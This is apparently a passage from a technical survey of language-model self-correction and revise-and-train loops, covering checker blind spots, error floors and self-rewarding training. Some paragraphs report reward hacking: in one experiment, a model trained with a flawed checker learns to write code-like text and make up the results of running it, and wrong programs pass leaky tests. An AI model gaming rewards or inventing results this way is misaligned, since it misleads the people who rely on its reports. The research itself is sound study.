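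Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better use of the reasoning. When it judged Qwen3-8B's factual answers, reading the reasoning reduced the wrong answers it accepted from 22.0% to 5.8% of all answers, but increased the right answers it rejected from 2.2% to 10.2%. A stronger checker can catch errors that the drafting model misses, unless both models make the same error.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct more of their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. A simpler explanation is that a stronger model answers the easier questions correctly the first time, so its remaining errors are on hard ones. Either way, the share of errors that self-review misses could rise as a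 model improves, much as β rose in the simulation by Rajput and colleagues.

### Reviews that leave answers no better, or make them worse

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its reasoning without outside feedback, did not reliably improve that reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They traced some of the gains in earlier papers to using the answer key to decide when to stop revising. If revision stops once an answer matches the key, the model can correct wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones.

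*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found the same flaw in several well-known studies. Other studies had started from needlessly weak drafts. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone on general tasks. The difficulty was mostly in getting reliable feedback, since models could usually revise an answer once they had a reliable account of what was wrong with it. Kamoi and colleagues also criticized many studies for comparing a revised answer only with the first draft. Reviewing a draft takes extra computation, which might be better used to sample several answers and take the most common one.

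Also in 2024, Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far a model's opinion of its own text drifts from the text's real quality. They defined a model's self-bias as

(1/*n*) Σ (model's score − true score),

taken over *n* of its outputs, so that a positive value means the model overrates itself. In their translation test, models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, listed the errors in each translation, and revised it up to ten times. A minor error cost one point and a major one five, down to a minimum of −25. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

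GPT-4 and Gemini rated their own translations as improving over the ten iterations. BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, showed no improvement. A graduate student who annotated samples of the Yoruba translations found no measurable gain either. GPT-4's self-bias, measured against the student's scores, grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points.

One of the Yoruba sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated it as being about "four rats" that had developed diabetes. After two revisions these errors remained, and the main change was that "At this point" had become "Presently". The human score was −11 for both versions, but the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to 0, the score for a perfect translation.

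The models' scores rise partly because a revision replaces the previous version only if it scores higher. A revise-and-train loop that used the same rule would choose its training text by those inflated scores.

The models in these early studies are now old, and 2026 experiments on newer ones give a more detailed picture. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) still describes self-correction as limited without external feedback. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of reasoning problems. Each model wrote its solution in separate steps and judged whether the answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and rewrote the solution from there.

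With one self-check per attempt, the models flagged 68.3% of wrong answers, leaving a blind-spot rate of about 32%, but they also flagged a third of the right ones. They changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Because these percentages apply to different groups, the net effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. If 60 of 100 answers start out right, the model makes six or seven of them wrong and corrects two or three of the others. At these rates, self-checking raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 36%.

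Making the check stricter or looser didn't solve the problem. Samanta and colleagues also sampled nine verdicts per answer and had the models revise an answer only when all nine verdicts were "wrong". The models then made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 3.5% of the wrong ones. About 65% of the wrong answers passed the check.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, found a similar weakness in a model that works with images. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around an object described by a phrase, such as a zebra looking to the left, then showed it the box on the image and asked it to correct the position. The untrained model's first box was right in 79.6% of cases, but its third was right in only 17.0%. After training on corrections, the best of the model's three boxes was right in 82.0% of cases,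 an apparent gain of 2.4 percentage points over the untrained model's first box. An earlier version of the paper reported this gain as a success, but picking the best box requires knowing the correct answer. The trained model's last box was right in only 64.0% of cases.

In another test, Tripathy and Krishnan secretly replaced the model's own box on the image with the correct one. They scored each new box the model drew by its overlap with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Seeing the correct box made little difference, with an average overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.63 when the model saw its own box. However, the model was prompted to look for mistakes in whatever box it saw, and it had been trained to move away from faulty boxes. The experiment shows that this model didn't recognise the correct box, but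 it might have copied the box if it had been told it was correct. The study also covers only one small model.

### When self-review works, and whether training can teach it

Madaan and colleagues reported gains from Self-Refine, including large ones in dialogue, and these are the main evidence that a model can find the errors in its own drafts. Kamoi and colleagues object that some of the first drafts came from poor prompts, including ones with mislabeled examples, while the revision prompts were sound. They make a similar point about Constitutional AI, where the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless reply. A better first prompt might have made the revision unnecessary.

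This objection matters less for a revise-and-train loop than for a test of self-correction. The loop only needs revisions that are better than the drafts, and training can then build the better instructions into the model. But because the improvement comes from what people wrote in the revision prompt, it isn't evidence that the model can find errors the prompt doesn't point to.

Self-review works on tasks where checking is much easier than writing. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check the names one at a time. In one test by Xu and colleagues, models had to write a text that included about thirty given words. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth iteration. GPT-4 started at about 40% and had more trouble spotting the few words it had left out. Neither model improved much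 after the fifth iteration.

Samanta and colleagues also found that models could repair many answers once they knew which ones were wrong. Accuracy rose by 20–40% when models learned this from an answer key. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if it restarted from a point before the first real error, and the larger models usually found such a point. The process also stopped once an answer matched the key, so some of the gain may come from repeated attempts, a possibility they leave open.

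The gain was smaller without the answer key. Most of the damage occurred when a model called an answer wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, or ran out of attempts without accepting any answer. Restoring the original answer in both cases turned the net loss into a net gain, and the method beat Self-Refine on every model except the smallest. A training loop could use the same rule to keep doubtful revisions out of its data, but errors the model never flagged would remain.

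Training can also improve a model's ability to refine its drafts. Kamoi and colleagues found that fine-tuning made self-correction work when there was enough data, often more than 100,000 examples, with feedback from people or stronger models. RISE trained models to revise with the help of an answer key. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two more methods, both using reinforcement learning: SCoRe trains a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R trains it to check and correct its work using signals about final answers and individual steps.

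Such training may teach a model to be cautious about revising. Tripathy and Krishnan followed their fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its last box was close to the correct one. This raised the accuracy of the last box from 64.0% to 73.9%, but the first box was still more accurate, at 79.4%. The model had mostly learned to leave its first answer alone, and its confidence in a box remained only weakly related to whether the box was right.

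## What should happen over many rounds to an error the checker misses?

In each round of a revise-and-train loop, the checker has another chance to catch an error it missed before. Whether the error eventually disappears depends on how often the checker accepts it compared with how often it accepts right answers.

### How filtering changes the odds

For a single prompt, let *R* be the share of the model's outputs that are right and *W* the share that contain a particular error. The checker accepts right outputs at rate *a* and this error at rate *b*, so the accepted outputs contain the two in the proportion *aR* to *bW*. Suppose also that training is faithful, meaning that the updated model writes each kind of output exactly as often as it appears in the training set. The odds of right over wrong in the next round are then

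*R*′/*W*′ = (*a*/*b*) × (*R*/*W*).

After *n* rounds at the same rates, the starting odds against the error have been multiplied by (*a*/*b*)ⁿ. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the error dies out, and if *b* is larger, the error takes over. In both cases, how common the error is at the start affects only how long this takes. If the rates are equal, the odds stay the same.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, 30% contain visible errors and 10% contain an invisible error. The checker accepts 90% of the right outputs, 10% of those with visible errors and 90% of those with the invisible error. Out of 100 outputs, it accepts 54 right ones, 3 with visible errors and 9 with the invisible error. Training on these 66 makes 54/66 = 81.8% of the next round's outputs right.

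| | Right | Visible errors | Invisible error | Total error (*q*) | Unseen error (*q*β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 12.0% |
| After one round | 81.8% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| After two rounds | 85.3% | 0.5% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| In the long run | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 12.9% |

Total error falls from 40% to 14.3%, so the loop looks successful to anyone who tests only overall accuracy. But the invisible error grows by almost half and becomes the only error left. As the visible errors disappear, outputs the checker accepts take their place, in the existing ratio of six right to one wrong. Unseen error, the share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted, rises slightly, and the blind-spot rate β climbs from 30% to 90%.

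A small change in how often the checker accepts the invisible error can greatly change the long-run error rate. If the checker accepts it 95% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer looks a little tidier than the right one, total error falls to 16.1% after two rounds, then rises past its original 40% in round 26. After 50 rounds, about 71% of the outputs contain the invisible error. If the checker accepts it only 80% of the time, the ratio of invisible errors to right outputs halves about every six rounds.

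These cases would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. ReST-EM, for example, ran for three rounds on mathematics. In the cases here, three rounds reduce total error from 40% to 10.5%, 14.3% or 16.4%, depending on whether the checker accepts the invisible error 80%, 90% or 95% of the time, so all three look like large improvements.

### How much a round can gain

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a checker contributes to a single round. Let *J*(*f*) be the average true quality of the outputs of a model *f*, such as its accuracy. Let *f*[*w*] be the same outputs after reweighting, where the weight *w* depends on the score from a checker *g*. A simple filter gives each output a weight of 1 or 0. The generation-verification gap is

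gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*]) − *J*(*f*),

the rise in average quality from reweighting alone, before any training. The training that follows may reproduce the reweighted outputs imperfectly, which gives the bound

*J*(next) − *J*(now) ≥ gap − training error,

where the training error is the largest possible difference in quality between the updated model and the reweighted outputs.

For outputs that are either right or wrong, the gap from filtering works out as

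gap = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − β) / (share of outputs accepted).

In the invented example, the first round's gap is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.66 = 0.218, or 21.8 percentage points. It falls to 3.4 points in the second round and 0.4 in the third. The gap shrinks because β approaches *a* as the remaining errors are the ones the checker accepts as readily as right answers. A model can therefore still make errors when the gap is near zero. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds when real models checked themselves.

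The bound applies to average quality, so a particular error can spread in a round that improves the model overall. Comparing accuracy before and after training can also mislead, because a fine-tuned model sometimes scores higher than the reweighted outputs only because it has learned the answer format a benchmark requires. Song and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the gap itself.

### Where repeated selection ends

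The long-run ratio of six to one in the example is a case of a more general theorem. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied models that retrain on the outputs people choose. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, offers four images per request, and the one that a user enlarges may end up in a later training set. If people choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output *x* by

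e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r* over the model's outputs),

where *r*(*x*) is the reward, a measure of how much people like *x*. With enough rounds, the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. In the example, right outputs and the invisible error share the highest acceptance rate, so both survive in their original proportion.

Choosing among only a few candidates slows this down, since with four images no image can become more than four times as likely in one round. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a loop that mixes real data into every round stays within a bounded distance of the real data. In the invented example, mixing in real data could remove an error that the checker can't detect. Once only correct outputs and that error remain, replacing a tenth of each training set with correct answers from outside would cut the error's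 share of outputs by a tenth per round.

Many errors are matters of degree, such as an estimate that is somewhat too high. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this case for linear regression, where the model estimates a set of numbers and generates data from its estimate. The checker keeps the data that are roughly consistent with its own estimate, and the model refits to those data. They proved that the model converges to the checker's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct.

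Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8 and the checker's estimate is 10.5. If each round halves the distance to the checker's estimate, the model moves to 9.25, then 9.88, then 10.19, and settles at 10.5. Its error shrinks from 2 to about 0.1 in two rounds and then grows to 0.5. Yi and colleagues found the same kind of convergence in simulations of sixty rounds, and the model reached the wrong value sooner when the checker was stricter.

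In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for forty rounds on the 10% of its output that a checker rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.2 on FID, a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. That checker had been trained on the same 60,000 digits, so it brought in a great deal of outside information. With weaker checkers, quality levelled off early or declined.

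Reinforcement learning obeys a similar rule. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues treat GRPO as a contest between kinds of answer, in which training raises those with above-average rewards. If *p* is the share of wrong outputs for a prompt, it changes over time according to

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*a* − β)/σ × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything apart from *a* − β is positive, so wrong outputs decline when the checker accepts right ones more often, and multiply when it accepts wrong ones more often. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when *a* − β was positive and fell when it was negative.

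They conclude that a noisy but useful checker slows learning without changing where it ends. That conclusion depends on using one false-accept rate for every kind of error. In the example, the overall *a* − β starts at 0.6, which looks safe, but it is zero for the invisible error, so the overall value shrinks towards zero as the visible errors disappear.

An exact tie is also unlikely to last. GRPO uses a small group of samples, which causes random fluctuations that Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. In the standard model of drift between two equally fit types, one eventually takes over by chance, and each type's probability of taking over equals its current share. The invisible error would therefore have about a one-in-seven chance of taking over.

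In Rad and colleagues' equations, training also favours the accepted solution that is already most common. They derive this for competing correct solutions, but the update depends only on rewards, so the result should extend to an error that earns the same reward. If the model writes that error more often than any single correct solution, the equations predict that the error will come to dominate the model's outputs.

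### The error floor, and a simulation that fell below it

Some loops replace rejected outputs with right answers instead of discarding them. Right answers then take over the share that the caught errors held, so the share of errors the checker misses doesn't automatically grow. Replacement doesn't directly reduce that share either, and Rajput and colleagues built their theory of an error floor on this.

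Let *q* be the model's error rate and β the checker's blind-spot rate, the share of those errors it misses. The loop trains on corrections to the detectable error, *d* = *q*(1 − β), but gets no corrections for the unseen error, *u* = *q*β. If the checker's blind region stays fixed and correcting detectable errors doesn't change the unseen ones, *d* shrinks to zero and *u* stays at its initial value, *q*₀β₀. This is also the delivered error, the rate of wrong answers that still reach users after a teacher has replaced the rejected ones.

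Corrections may also teach the model something that helps with unseen errors. To include this spillover, Rajput and colleagues write one round as

*d*′ = (1 − *c*)*d*

*u*′ = *u* − γ(*d* − *d*′) + α*u*.

Here *c* is the fraction of detectable error that the loop corrects, and γ is the amount of unseen error that disappears with each unit of detectable error. The last term applies only to self-training, in which the model also trains on its accepted outputs, including the false accepts. α is the strength of that reinforcement. Without self-training, the delivered error ends at *q*₀β₀ − γ*d*₀, so *q*₀β₀ is only a rough upper limit on the floor.

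Rajput and colleagues tested this theory in the simulation with a small classifier introduced in the first section. The classifier sorted inputs into ten classes. In a region covering 70% of the inputs, the checker accepted whatever the classifier answered, and elsewhere it compared the answer with its own. They ran several versions of the loop, each with 20 random seeds.

| Version | Delivered error | Classifier's own error |
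|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with no training | 33.4% | 43.8% |
| Self-training on accepted answers and corrections | 29.6% | 35.6% |
| Training on corrections only | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Perfect checker, training on every input | 0% | 24.8% |

Both learning loops with the imperfect checker brought the delivered error below the predicted floor of 33.4%. In the corrections-only loop, γ was about 0.83, so roughly eight unseen errors disappeared for every ten detectable ones. Self-training did worse than corrections alone, as expected, because it uses false accepts as targets. Spillover still outweighed the reinforcement from those false accepts, although Rajput and colleagues had thought self-training might push the delivered error above 33.4%.

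The zero in the last row is for the whole system, in which a perfect checker catches every wrong answer and the teacher replaces it. The classifier alone still gets about a quarter of the inputs wrong. In another control, where a perfect checker supplied corrections only for wrong answers, the classifier's own error ended at 28.3%. The imperfect checker therefore added only about two percentage points to the classifier's own error, although it left users with far more wrong answers.

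The simulation's design made some floor almost inevitable, because inputs in the blind region never entered the corrective training set. The design did not predetermine the amount of spillover, but it may be unusually large because the blind region was an arbitrary slice of the inputs, so rules learned outside it probably worked inside it too. If a language model's blind spot comes from a missing fact, correcting its other mistakes may not supply that fact. Rajput and colleagues could not measure the floor on real language models, because their loop made those models worse.

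### When the model is its own checker

If the model does the checking, the acceptance rates come from the model too. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gains from such a loop to sharpening, in which training moves the model toward responses that it already rates highly but seldom writes. Sharpening creates no new information, which is consistent with the principle in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source.

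They define a sharpened model as one that approximately picks

the response *y* with the largest *r*ₛₑₗ𝒻(*y* | *x*),

where *r*ₛₑₗ𝒻 is a score that the model gives its own responses. For their proofs they use the simplest such score, log π(*y* | *x*), the logarithm of the probability that the starting model assigns to the whole response. A model can easily compute this score for a response it has in front of it. Finding the response with the highest score can be extremely hard, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Choosing the likeliest token at each step doesn't always find it. Sharpening does this search during training, so that the model can later produce the preferred response directly.

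In one version of the method, the model writes many responses to each prompt and trains on the one it scores highest. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step with fifty responses per prompt, on seven models and six tasks. Selection often beat the usual practice of choosing the most likely token at each step, and training on the selected responses preserved some of the gain.

The number of samples needed to find the model's highest-rated response, *y\**, depends on coverage, the average over prompts of 1/π(*y\** | *x*), where π(*y\** | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y\** for prompt *x*. If the model writes *y\** once in 200 attempts on average, fifty samples have only a 22% chance of including it. Huang and colleagues proved that any method restricted to sampling and scoring responses from the starting model needs more samples as coverage, defined this way, rises. Reinforcement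 learning that deliberately explores can sometimes get around this limit.

Sharpening makes a model's most likely response even more likely, so it reduces errors when that response is right and entrenches them when it is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives one right response a probability of 40% and spreads the rest over many different mistakes. After full sharpening, it always gives the right response. If the model instead gives a particular mistake 40% and the right response 35%, full sharpening makes it produce that mistake every time, and accuracy falls from 35% to zero. Training with a majority-vote reward similarly tends to strengthen whichever answer is already most common.

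*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more hopeful theory, in which the influence of a poor initial model fades over the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of a measure of how bad the initial model was, and larger samples per round speed up the process. This could help a model that starts out scattered and uncertain. But whether the model ends up correct still depends on whether its own scores favour right answers.

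### Where the assumptions fail

The odds calculation treats each prompt separately, but fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Training can therefore spread improvements from one prompt to others, but it can also spread bad habits. How much a habit spreads depends on how often the checker accepts the outputs it produces. Even if the checker accepts every right answer, a sound method that reaches the right answer only 20% of the time has an acceptance rate of 20%. A bad habit that the checker always accepts is accepted five times as often. If the bad habit started in 5% of outputs and the sound method produced the rest, the bad habit would overtake it in two rounds if nothing else changed.

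In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that accepted correct answers but also any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result of running it. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of ordinary working. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker.

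Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the accepted pattern was at first and on whether it tended to accompany right answers. The average false-accept rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value, and accuracy levelled off too low. When the researchers accepted only the half of that range on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes but training went worse, probably because the errors now all pushed the model in the same direction.

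These were artificial faults, and ordinary ones may be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models on Python tasks whose standard tests let some wrong programs through every time, and compared this with training on a much larger set of tests. Over 400 steps, the share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed level in two of the models and fell in the third. In the main model, accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 percentage points lower than with the larger test set. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing errors without spreading them. That is close to what the odds formula predicts for a tie, but the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short.

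Acceptance rates also change as the model does, even if the checker stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An error could therefore become rarer in early rounds and more common in later ones. When the model being trained is also the checker, its ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions change at the same time. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) assumes that solving improves faster than checking, so the gap between them closes. In this theory, that gap drives progress, and a larger initial gap leads to a better final model.

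Training never follows the theory exactly either. Gupta and Joshi compare two models trained with randomly flipped rewards. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, close to the 75.9% it scored with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. At that rate *a* − β was 0.4, for which the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

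## What happens when the model is the only judge of its work?

In some training loops, the model alone decides which of its answers to train on, and no information about correctness enters the training data after an initial stage. Addition is useful for studying such loops because researchers can check the model's answers against the true sums while keeping those sums out of the training data. They can also make the problems gradually harder by adding digits.

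### A model that taught itself to add longer numbers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) built a loop of this kind called SECToR. They started with ByT5, a model with 582 million parameters that got 4% of one-digit sums right. They trained it on correct examples generated by a script, with one to six digits, in two forms. In fast addition, the model writes the whole answer at once. In slow addition, it adds the last digits and states the shorter sum that remains, so 141 + 123 becomes a final 4 and 14 + 12.

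After this training, the model could do slow addition almost perfectly with seven-digit numbers, which it had not been trained on, but it was still poor at fast addition of that length. SECToR therefore uses slow addition to work out answers and trains the model to give them directly. The improved model then moves on to eight digits. This is expert iteration with step-by-step reasoning in place of the tree search.

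SECToR filters the model's answers with two consistency checks. In the first, the model shortens a problem by one digit and guesses the rest by fast addition. It repeats this on the shortened problem, making up to five guesses in total, and SECToR keeps the most common answer. An error in the fourth step affects only the last two guesses, so the first three can still form a majority. In the second check, the model solves both *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, and SECToR discards the problem if the answers differ.

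These checks catch errors that change when a problem is presented differently. If a model always dropped the leading 1 of a sum, it would give 25 instead of 125 for both 58 + 67 and 67 + 58, and the answer would pass the second check.

The loop ran for 22 rounds of addition, from seven-digit numbers to 28-digit ones, and failed in the 29-digit round as errors accumulated. Zhang and Parkes call this build-up from round to round "error avalanching". The last successful version added 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and 2% at 34. A smaller model, with 300 million parameters, learned from correct examples of up to eight digits and reached 24 digits before it failed.

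People still supplied some of the safeguards against error. The researchers based the second check on the fact that the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum. They also let the model move to longer numbers only when it scored 100% on slow addition and at least 75% on fast addition in a separate test. Zhang and Parkes describe scoring answers against reference answers, so the reference answers seem to have determined when each round could end, even though the model never trained on them.

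### How wrong answers spoil the next round

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studied the avalanche in more detail, mostly with models of only 14 million parameters. In each round of the addition experiments, a model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than those in the previous round, then trained on its answers. The original correct examples stayed in the training data throughout.

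The loop needed no filter for reverse addition, where the model reads and writes numbers from the last digit first, the order in which carries arise. A model that began with correct examples of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits with near-perfect accuracy. Ordinary addition, starting from 10 digits, broke down within ten rounds. In failed runs, training on wrong answers to *n*-digit problems made the model less accurate on problems with *n* + 1 digits, so it produced even worse answers for the next round of training.

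Lee and colleagues tested how much error the loop could tolerate by planting wrong answers in the reverse-addition data at round 5 or round 20 and running five more rounds. Accuracy held up to a threshold of error and then crashed. The threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5. In another test, they replaced answers in the newest batch with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well with up to 80% of that batch corrupted.

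That figure probably overstates how well a loop can withstand its own blind spots. Random answers don't teach a consistent wrong rule, but the models' real mistakes had a pattern. The models tended to get a digit off by one or leave out digits near the end of the answer. Planted errors that imitated this pattern did more damage than random ones. So did a model's own errors, when the share of correct answers was the same.

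An error could also persist without spreading. Lee and colleagues retested a model on 19-digit addition problems after its wrong answers to them had been used in training. Its accuracy on them fell over later rounds, so more training reinforced the mistakes. Yet models could memorise such mistakes as exceptions and still learn to add longer numbers correctly.

Simple filters greatly improved the results. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the loop for ordinary addition ran for 60 rounds, and accuracy stayed above 98% on numbers of up to 70 digits. Multiplication was harder, and a model that started with correct examples of up to five digits by five scored only 13.7% on six-by-six problems after seven unfiltered rounds. Generating five times as many unfiltered answers made the results worse.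 With the length filter and a rule that at least four of five separately trained models had to agree, accuracy was near perfect on six-by-six problems at round 7 and on nine-by-nine problems by round 31.

The length filter runs without an answer key, but the researchers had used one to learn that wrong answers were often too short. For a task without a key, they would have had to guess what the errors looked like.

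High average accuracy can also hide a weakness. Random sums rarely involve long chains of carries, so Lee and colleagues built a test for them. After ten rounds, a model trained on ordinary addition got only 80% of the sums right when a carry ran through 20 digits.

### Why the gains run out

General-purpose language models have to judge more varied work. Song and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, all of them base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and then judged them, for example by giving reasons and then a score from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers the model rated highly.

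They concluded that small models cannot improve themselves, but their results on grade-school word problems were mixed. For the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, six of eight ways of checking lowered accuracy. The Qwen-2 model of the same size gained 4.6 percentage points with one cut-off for accepting answers and lost 6.6 with another. A developer would need some problems with known answers to choose between cut-offs.

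Larger models started with more right answers but did not keep improving for longer. Song and colleagues repeated the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The largest model began with about 75% of its answers right. When the 7-billion-parameter model rated answers as correct or incorrect without giving reasons, the gap disappeared after one round.

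The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average single-attempt accuracy is 31%. With 100 attempts, it almost always solves the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so its pass@100 is about 93%. If a round of training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, single-attempt accuracy rises to 45% while pass@100 falls to 50%. The model looks better on most tests, but it no longer produces any correct answers to the second problem that a later round could select.

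In the experiments, pass@k rose over the rounds when *k* was small and fell when *k* was large. The fall did not occur when Song and colleagues used the true answers to filter the 7-billion-parameter model's work. It did occur when they used the 72-billion-parameter model, a stronger checker from the same family, because on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

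Some tasks showed almost no gap even in the first round. On trivia questions, self-checking changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Small sudoku puzzles should be easier to check than to solve, but self-checking gave all but the largest models almost no improvement. It raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to about 26%.

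### The best evidence for closed loops

Other experiments have produced larger gains without checking individual answers against an outside source. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model scored its own replies to general requests. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own exam questions as well as the answers. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), models trained on their own programs without any checks on those programs.

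| Loop | Rounds | Main result | What still came from outside, besides pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% | 3,200 human-written examples, 1,630 judging examples matched to human rankings, requests written by another model, and Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop training |
| Sick and colleagues | 7, with tests of up to 20 | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, rose from 37.5% to 47.7% | A list of topics and a starting model already trained to follow instructions |
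| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | 1 | Score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3% | About 10,000 programming problems and a starting model already trained to follow instructions |

Yuan and colleagues built a self-rewarding model from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. For each request, the model wrote four replies and scored each out of five. The researchers then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model wrote and judged the replies in the next round, so its judgment could improve along with its writing.

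The model's judgment improved, but mostly before the self-judged rounds began. When it compared two replies, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time after training on human-written examples alone, and 78.7% once the researchers added the judging examples. The two self-judged rounds raised this only to 81.7%.

The gains in writing are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 decided which replies won, the replies more than doubled in length, and judges often favour longer text. The researchers agreed with GPT-4's verdicts when they compared replies blind on 50 requests, so length may not explain all of the gains. The model improved less in mathematics and logic than in writing, and its scores fell on tests with answer keys. Over the two rounds, they dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school word problems and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method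 mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar self-judging loop for three rounds. The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The proposed explanation is that every round used the same requests, so new ones might have delayed the decline.

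**On-Policy Self-Training.** An October 2026 experiment by Sick and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a closed loop can run for many rounds without collapse. Google's Gemma 4 E2B received only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and wrote a question, reasoning and an answer for each. It then answered the question again in a new prompt and in a paraphrased form, and the researchers kept the question only if all the answers matched. They also discarded questions that the model already answered the same way every time.

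Training used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher also received the reasoning and answer the model had written. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, which kept one bad batch from changing the targets abruptly. With averaging, the MMLU score peaked at 47.7% after seven rounds and was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds, compared with a high of only 38.1% without it.

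Most of the gain on MMLU probably came from abilities the model already had. It scored 47.7% when it answered without reasoning first, but the untrained model scored 69.9% when it could reason before answering, and self-training raised that only to 71.1%. On grade-school word problems, self-training raised the score with reasoning more, from 72.7% to 80.9%. The starting model's instruction training doesn't seem to have been essential, because a Qwen3 base model improved too.

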